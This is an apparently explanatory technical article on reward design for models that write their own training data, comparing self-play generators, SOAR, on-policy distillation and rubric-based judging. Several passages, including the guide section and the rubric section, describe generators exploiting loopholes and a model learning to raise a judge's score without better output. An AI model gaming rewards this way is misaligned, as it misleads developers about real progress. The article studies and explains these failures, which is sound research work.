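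The guide rates three things: relevance to the original theorem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether there are redundant premises (1 if so, 0 if not). If the complexity is 3 or 4, the quality score is zero. Otherwise it is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}).$$

Suppose the student has proved each of two theorems once in eight attempts. The first, a directly useful lemma, might have a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises, so its quality score is 6 and its reward is $0.875 \times 6 = 5.25$. The second, a string of unrelated "or" clauses, has a complexity of at least 3 and earns zero. The program then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.

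Multiplying the scores also means that each can rule out some bad problems that the other would reward. A copy of the original theorem has a relevance of 0 under the rubric, but it can still get 3 points for a neat conclusion and no redundant premises. Since the student hasn't proved the original, it will usually fail on the copy too, so the difficulty reward and the product are both zero.

### The human judgement behind the guide

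The name "self-guided" understates how much people contributed. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the generated problems, noted the flaws and changed the guide's prompt to penalise them. The rubric explicitly mentions conclusions with several "or" clauses, so their finding that the guide keeps such conclusions rare partly shows that the generator follows a rule they wrote after seeing the problem. A generator in another subject would probably exploit other loopholes, and someone would have to read its output to spot them. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because before that the guide produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time.

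The guide's measured benefit is small. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems that the student had proved at least once during training, and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences under 1.1 points, and this one is not much larger, at 1.6. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout the run, and the long "or" statements appeared only late in training, so the guide might matter more in a longer run.

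Showing the generator the unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more. With a fixed prompt and the solve rate as its only reward, the generator wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the student did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The full method's estimated final solve rate was 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's. A fixed generator given the unsolved theorems produced a smaller improvement, because the student soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote.

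After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter student had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. By then the student had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem it was still working on, and had trained on its successes. This is useful if you want proofs of those particular theorems, but it doesn't mean the student is better at proving theorems in general. The researchers also report that the student solved almost 10% of 1,346 theorems they had selected because ordinary reinforcement learning never solved them. However, self-play made twice as many attempts, and a second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few of them too.

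The solve-rate reward also depends on some randomness in the student's answers, because the generator can only find problems of intermediate difficulty while the student varies its attempts. When Bailey and colleagues trained the student with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the student soon gave nearly the same proof every time. Most solve rates became 0 or 1, so the generator's reward disappeared, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

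### Rewarding measured progress on hard problems

The diversity reward and the guide both correct the proxy from outside. Sundaram and colleagues instead reward the generator for what the proxy is supposed to predict, the student's improvement on real problems. They call their method SOAR. Generator and student both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the target problems come from MATH and HARP, two collections of competition problems. One step of the outer loop goes as follows:

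1. The generator writes four datasets of 64 questions with answers. Its prompt never changes and contains no example problems, because in early tests the generator tended to copy them.
2. Four copies of the student train on each dataset for ten steps of reinforcement learning, with the generator's answers as the key.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard problems once. The reward for a dataset is the average gain in accuracy over the starting student.
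4. The generator updates with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences stay tiny.
5. The program discards the 16 students.

The improvements are small. One extra correct answer out of 64 adds about 0.016. When the average reward over three steps passes 0.01, the program keeps one of the students trained on the best dataset and makes it the new starting point. The generator then has to find questions that help this better student. The program also saves the 64 questions that led to the promotion.

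This reward takes far more computation than a solve rate. One run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, while SEAL's two rounds used about 24 GPU-hours. The reward also requires labelled hard problems. Sundaram and colleagues had 359 from MATH and 714 from HARP for training. Finding problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts took 640,000 attempts on MATH alone.

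### Progress compared with the proxy

For the comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other generators with the $1-s$ reward, using 32 attempts per question and otherwise the same procedure. They then trained new students on each generator's questions together with the hard training problems. The table gives the percentage of unseen hard problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

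| Training questions | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Plus 128 from a generator rewarded by solve rate | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Plus 128 from a generator rewarded by progress | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Plus 128 to 256 saved at promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Plus 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Plus all 6,750 human-written MATH questions | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Generators rewarded for progress did better on both sets, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Sundaram and colleagues trained four progress-rewarded generators for each set and only three with the solve-rate reward. One of those three was nearly useless and accounts for much of the gap. Given the variation between runs, the five-point lead on MATH is only about one standard error. On OlympiadBench, a third set of problems, generators rewarded for progress on MATH did no better than those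 rewarded by solve rate (9.0% against 9.1%), although generators rewarded for progress on HARP reached 11.1%.

The difference in variety is much clearer. The researchers measured it with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different questions a set contains. In sets of 128 questions, the untrained generator produced the equivalent of about 35 different ones, the two kinds of progress-rewarded generator produced 32 and 35, and the solve-rate generators produced only 11. Progress-based rewards preserved variety without a separate reward for diversity. One likely reason is that SOAR rewards whole datasets, and 64 versions of one easy exercise probably won't help a student much with unfamiliar problems. The solve-rate reward for a dataset is just the average over its questions, so repetition doesn't lower it.

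This was a plain solve-rate generator, with neither OpenSIR's diversity reward nor a guide, and it was not given the problems that the student was failing. Bailey and colleagues' plain version also failed to beat ordinary reinforcement learning. These results are a good reason not to use a solve rate alone, but nobody has compared SOAR with an improved proxy using equal compute. Sundaram and colleagues narrowed their claim in a later conference abstract, which compares SOAR with "intrinsic learnability rewards" instead of intrinsic rewards in general.

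The results also suggest that developers who have suitable easier questions should try those before SOAR. On MATH, 128 ordinary human-written questions worked slightly better than the generated ones. Training directly on the hard MATH problems with four times as many attempts per problem gave 12.4%, well below SOAR's result. On HARP, the questions saved at promotions matched 128 human-written MATH questions and beat 128 HARP questions, which gave 8.7%. But all of these students remain weak, and those trained on SOAR's questions solved less than 2% of the hard problems with a single attempt.

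### Whether the generated solutions have to be correct

Only about a third of SOAR's most useful questions had fully correct solutions, so Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure and coherence matter more than whether its answer is correct. The judge model's full ratings support only part of this conclusion.

| Judge's rating | Untrained generator | Rewarded by solve rate | Rewarded by progress | Saved at promotions |
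|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question is complete and solvable | 53.6% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Answer is also correct | 23.2% | 55.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Question is ambiguous | 42.4% | 33.6% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| Answer has an arithmetic error | 23.7% | 5.7% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

The saved questions taught students more than those from the solve-rate generators, but they were complete and solvable about as often (64.6% against 63.5%), so being well formed can't explain their advantage. Their variety could. The solve-rate generators wrote more correct answers, which is unsurprising given their reward. It is zero unless the student reaches the generator's answer at least once, and that happens more often when the answer is right.

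The experiment shows that a set of questions can be useful even if most of its answers are wrong. Correct answers might still help, but nobody trained students on the same questions with the answers corrected. That comparison would be informative, and a stronger model would need to correct only a few hundred answers.

OpenSIR's results seem to conflict with SOAR's, because the student's gains almost vanished when the share of reference answers that GPT-5 agreed with fell to 42%. The source of the wrong answers may explain the difference. In SOAR, the generator writes the reference answers. If it makes an arithmetic mistake, the student will rarely make the same one, so none of the student's attempts match and the question has little effect on the student. OpenSIR instead uses a majority vote, which reinforces the student's most common mistake when the majority is wrong. Wrong answers should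 therefore do more harm in OpenSIR, though neither SOAR nor OpenSIR tested this directly.

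## Rewards that need no answer key

SEAL's generator never sees the questions about a passage, but its reward depends on them. Zweiger and colleagues count this dependence among the method's main limitations. Every passage needs reference questions and answers, and every ARC puzzle needs a held-out output, so a developer can't run the outer loop on unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues hope that models will one day read new academic papers and write their own explanations to train on, but new papers don't come with reference questions and answers. In the follow-up by Cheong and colleagues, the model designed its own templates, but each template was still scored with SQuAD's questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader.

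Some other methods need less supervision. MASS can use final answers instead of worked solutions, DPG can reward a lower loss on plain text, and self-play can reward a solve rate. A developer can also replace the answer key with questions the model writes itself, a stronger model's corrections, or a judge's score for the self-edit.

### A teacher that corrects the student's own responses

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate answers generated by a stronger teacher model. It learns to continue from the teacher's text, but not from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the response, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in it.

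Suppose that the student has to count some items and has just written "so there are". It gives "three" a probability of 0.7, "four" 0.2 and a third word 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05. In the version used by *Ask to Distill* (October 2026), each candidate token $v$ gets the advantage

$$\bar p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. The bar means that the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 over the student's 16 most probable tokens. Here "three" gets −1.36 and "four" gets 0.29, so training moves the student from "three" towards "four". A response of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 such corrections, and the program never needs the right answer.

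A question is therefore a complete training example even without an answer. It only has to elicit student outputs that the teacher can usefully correct, and the generator learns to write such questions.

### One question through the reward

The generator starts as a copy of the student. A fixed prompt asks it for a new maths problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. One published question is a short counting problem in which B and S form a single block, leaving four items: U, E, C and the block. The program scores a question like this:

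1. The frozen student answers it once. Here it wrote 1,241 tokens, counted three items instead of four and got the wrong answer.
2. The frozen teacher reads this response and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The program computes a score $s_t$ for each position $t$ from the disagreement between the two models.
4. It adds up the scores and adjusts the total for the length of the response and for similar questions in the batch.
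5. GRPO compares the results for eight questions written from the same prompt and updates the generator.

Let $A_t$ be the student's 16 most probable tokens at position $t$, and let $U_t$ contain these and the teacher's 16. With probabilities rescaled over $U_t$ where there is a bar, the score is

$$\delta_t = \sum_{v\in U_t}\bar p_T(v)\ln\frac{\bar p_T(v)}{\bar p_S(v)},\qquad \omega_t=\sum_{v\in A_t}p_T(v),\qquad s_t=\min\!\Big(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\Big)\,\omega_t.$$

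The first quantity, $\delta_t$, measures disagreement and is about 1.0 for the student that prefers "three". The constant $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, which sets the scale, is the 95th percentile of disagreement on 200 questions from the untrained generator. If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ were 2, this position would score 0.5.

The second quantity, $\omega_t$, is the teacher's total probability for tokens to which the student already assigns high probability. It is 1 in the example. If the teacher instead put 95% of its probability on a word outside the student's top 16, the score could be at most 0.05, however large the disagreement. The later training directly adjusts only those 16 tokens, so it could not directly teach the missing word.

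With the published settings, the reward for a question whose response has $L$ tokens is

$$R=\Big(1-0.3\,\frac{L}{7168}\Big)\,(1-c)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\sum_{t=1}^{L}s_t,$$

where 7,168 is the maximum length and $c$ is the share of the batch's 64 questions that belong to the same cluster of similar texts, including the question itself. The counting problem had a total score of 214. Dividing by $\sqrt{1241}$ gives 6.1, and the length factor is 0.95. If no other question in the batch resembles it, the reward is about 5.7. With 15 near-copies in the batch, it falls to 4.3, and if all 64 questions are near-copies, it is zero.

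A real geometry problem, which the student also got wrong, had a slightly higher total of 234. But that total was spread over 2,002 tokens of mostly routine algebra, so the same formula would give it only 4.7. The two models disagree more often about how to solve the counting problem, especially where the student has to decide what to count, even though that problem looks easier.

Even with the length factor, the reward keeps rising with response length up to the limit if the average score per token stays the same. A 7,168-token response gets about 1.8 times the reward of a 1,241-token one. The trained generator didn't exploit this. Across 1,000 of its questions, the student's responses were 20% shorter than on real competition problems, and their total score was 28% higher.

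The diversity factor is also narrow. The program measures similarity with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and the published threshold groups only texts that are about 90% similar. A problem rewritten with new names and numbers would often count as different.

### What scoring a question costs

Scoring a candidate requires the student to respond once and both models to read the response, but no student trains on the candidate. The generator's training run scores 3,840 questions, which would take 32 to 48 hours at SEAL's 30 to 45 seconds each. The original student then trains once, on a filtered selection from 20,000 new questions. The researchers count only the tokens in this final stage, so they don't claim that the whole procedure takes less computation than using real questions.

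### Whether disagreement predicts learning

The researchers tested this proxy reward on real maths questions in two ways. First, they gave a student a single update on one question and measured how much closer it moved to the teacher on 128 other questions. They repeated this for 1,500 questions, starting from the same student each time. The average score per token had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this improvement, or 0.40 after controlling for response length and the student's solve rate and uncertainty.

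This shows that the score predicts agreement with the teacher, but a student that agrees more with the teacher may not solve more problems. The second test measured accuracy. The researchers sorted about 16,500 questions into five groups by score and trained students on each group with the same number of tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.1% for the lowest-scoring group to 43.5% for the fourth, then dipped to 43.1% for the highest. The dip may be chance, but reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards high scores, where a further increase no longer clearly improved accuracy. OptimSyn's influence estimate flattened in a similar way.

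On these real questions, disagreement alone predicted the first kind of improvement almost as well as the full score (0.73 against 0.75). Yet removing $\omega_t$ from the generator's reward lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, by 6.2 points, possibly because real questions seldom produce the useless kind of disagreement, while a generator rewarded for disagreement alone learns to produce it.

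### Results and the choice of teacher

Each score in the table is an average over six maths benchmarks, six coding benchmarks, or three kinds of simulated customer service. The students in each row have the same teacher and differ only in the questions they trained on.

| Task and models | Before training | Untrained generator's questions | Real questions | Trained generator's questions | Teacher |
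|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 1.7B student, 4B teacher | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Maths, 1.5B student, 1.5B teacher | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| Maths, 7B student, 7B teacher | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Code, 4B student, 4B teacher | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Code, 4B student, 30B teacher | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Code, 3B student, 32B teacher | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 32.0 |
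| Customer service, 4B student, 4B teacher | 14.4 | 37.3 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 |

The trained generator gives the best result in every row. In the first two maths rows, however, about three quarters of the improvement comes from distillation on questions that the untrained generator could already write. Training the generator helps the 4B coding student most, adding about six points. For customer service, the trained generator leads real questions by about six successes in 400 attempts.

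A student trained on questions the teacher wrote without any reinforcement learning did worse than one trained on the small generator's rewarded questions, so using a stronger model as the generator isn't enough on its own. Students also did worse with questions from R-Zero, a self-play system whose generator learns from feedback about what a solver can do. They scored 1.6 to 3.9 points lower than students trained on the rewarded questions across all three maths settings, though R-Zero's questions were designed for reinforcement learning rather than distillation.

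A more capable teacher can produce a weaker student. The 4B coding student reached 39.6 with the 4B teacher but only 35.7 with the much stronger 30B teacher. The teacher also limits how far the process can go, because every question would be worth zero if the student matched its teacher exactly. The first round raised the average by 11.5 points, but repeating the procedure twice more with the updated student added only 0.44 points.

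Students seem to learn general habits from the generated questions as well as subject knowledge. A student trained only on generated coding questions improved by 7.2 points on maths, compared with 5.3 points for one trained on real coding questions. Some of these habits may be stylistic, because the reward treats a disagreement about phrasing the same as a disagreement about arithmetic.

### Where labels remain in distillation

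The reward uses the teacher's knowledge in place of an answer key, so the teacher's errors affect it too. The 4B maths teacher solves only about a third of the AIME 2026 problems, and its corrections count just as much when it is wrong. The reward does not require a question to have an answer, although a later filter removes questions with missing context.

The method also relies on labelled data outside the reward. The 4B maths teacher had already been trained with reinforcement learning on maths, which normally requires problems with known answers. The researchers also used labelled benchmarks, AMC 2023 for maths and LiveCodeBench for code, to choose which version of each student to report, and then included those benchmarks in the averages. Excluding AMC 2023 reduces the 1.5B student's lead over training on real questions from 1.1 points to 0.3, but increases the 1.7B student's lead from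 3.2 to 3.6, so the selection method doesn't explain the results as a whole.

A more basic difficulty with SEAL's original task is that the information in a passage may be new to the teacher too, and a teacher can't correct errors about information it lacks.

### Test questions written by the model

Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model write its own test questions. This could work because the model can answer questions about the passage much better with the passage in its prompt than without it, so the model with the passage can test the model without it.

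One way to set this up would be:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads the passage and writes ten questions with answers.
2. The program drops any question that the model answers correctly without the passage, and any that it fails to answer consistently with it.
3. The generator writes five self-edits without seeing the questions.
4. A student trains on each self-edit and takes the same test from memory.
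5. The reward is the gain over the starting score.

The order matters because a generator that also writes the test can raise its reward by making the test easy. If each self-edit came with its own questions, the generator could earn a high score by writing questions like "What is the capital of France?" Rewarding the gain rather than the score removes the benefit of questions the student can already answer, but the generator could still write questions only about the fact its self-edit repeats most often. Giving all five self-edits the same test prevents this. In SEAL, the generator and question writer would start with the same weights, so freezing the question writer also keeps the tests from changing as the generator learns.

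Misreadings are harder to remove. Suppose a passage says a bridge was started in 1883 and opened in 1886, and the model takes 1883 as the opening date. If the answer key contains this mistake, a student trained on an accurate self-edit gets at most nine out of ten, while a student trained on a self-edit with the same mistake can get ten. SEAL's rule of keeping the best of five would then select the self-edit with the error. A random mistake in the key would only add noise, but the same model writes both the key and the self-edit, so it is likely to misread the passage the same way in both. Checking whether the model's answers agree doesn't catch a mistake it makes every time.

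The model may also test whatever it would have put in the self-edit anyway. This risk is greatest with SEAL's question-and-answer prompt, because the training text and the test could then contain nearly the same questions. A high score would show that the student had memorised them, but not that it could answer questions from someone with other interests.

Self-Questioning Language Models (SQLM), a 2025 system, has one model propose coding problems and write unit tests, which are small programs that check a solution's output. A solver attempts each problem, and the proposer earns a reward when the test results suggest that the problem is neither trivial nor impossible. *Ask to Distill* used SQLM's problems as another source of questions for distillation. Students scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than with untrained questions, a much smaller gain than the largest ones from the disagreement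 reward. Distillation ignores the unit tests, so this comparison evaluates only the problems.

A computer can run a unit test without a judge, but the model still writes the expected output, and SQLM's proposer has no passage to check it against. OpenSIR and SOAR also work without a source text, and their model-written answers were often wrong. Answers copied from a passage should be more reliable, particularly names and dates.

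Human judgement still shapes the prompt that defines a good question and the rules for discarding bad ones. A grader also has to decide whether two differently worded answers match, as GPT-4.1 does in SEAL. To check whether the model's questions reward the right self-edits, a developer would need at least a small set of passages with questions from another source.

### Scoring the self-edit against a rubric

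A judge model can also score the self-edit itself against a rubric, before any student trains on it. This rubric determines the reward, whereas OptimSyn's rubrics guide the writing of training data. For a list of facts about a passage, the reward rubric might give up to four points for accuracy, four for covering the important details and two for stating one fact per line.

Having a judge score self-edits directly would greatly reduce the compute needed for SEAL's outer loop. One round would take 250 judge calls instead of 750 student runs and thousands of grading calls, though each judge call would involve more text. The judge could also penalise a false statement that no test question covers, which SEAL's reward can't do.

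In OptimSyn's medical experiments, the best reward based on quality ratings produced about 60% of the accuracy gain that the influence reward did with the full validation set. In Montessori-Instruct, the two kinds of reward performed similarly. A judge's opinion of training data can therefore be a useful reward, but it may miss part of what helps the student.

The text doesn't show a judge which facts the student has already learned. A judge would have even less information about SEAL's ARC self-edits, where it would have to guess from a few settings whether a learning rate will work. A rubric for SQuAD would probably reward long lists of separate facts, because Zweiger and colleagues had already found, by training students, that such lists work. In a new subject, someone would have to discover the right criteria before writing a rubric.

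A generator can also learn to raise the judge's score without improving its output. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes an early example in essay editing. One language model scored essays against a rubric, another revised them using its feedback, and people rated the essays separately. As the title indicates, repeated revision can cause this problem even without reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes it as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria. Writing a new rubric for each input may help, but the survey notes that this uses more tokens and takes longer.

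Another remedy is to revise the rubric during training. *AMARIS* (2026) argues that criteria fixed in advance can't account for how a model's behaviour will change. Its system stores analyses of past outputs and records of earlier rubric changes, and uses both to update the criteria. For self-edits, the system could add a penalty for padding once the lists grow longer without adding facts. Bailey and colleagues made this kind of correction to their guide by hand.

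Some methods remove the separate judge. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained scores its own responses against rubrics for each task. For self-edits, this would bring back shared misreadings, since the model would check its list using the same understanding of the passage it used to write the list.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) instead puts the rubric's criteria in a teacher's prompt and trains the student to match that teacher, much as on-policy distillation does. Average scores rose by 6.1 points on medical tasks and 4.9 on science tasks, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with a judge. GRPO with a stronger judge sometimes did better, but self-distillation needs only one response per prompt and no judge calls. The experiments trained models to answer questions, so they don't show whether the method would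 produce useful training data.

In all these cases, a person or another model still has to decide what the rubric should reward. A few real student runs could help with that decision. *EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that make a judge prefer the better of two responses. If $a^+$ is the better response, $a^-$ the worse one and $s$ the judge's score under the rubric, the rubric earns

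$$s(a^+) - s(a^-).$$

A rubric earns 3 if it leads to scores of 8 and 5, and −3 if it reverses them. In EvoLM, the pairs are the model's own responses. For self-edits, a developer could instead take pairs from one round of SEAL, where five scored edits for each of 50 passages give 500 pairs. Many of these pairs would differ only by chance, so it would be best to keep those with a wide gap in student accuracy. The resulting rubric could then score self-edits for passages that have no questions. The developer could occasionally run new students to check that its scores still predict what students learn.
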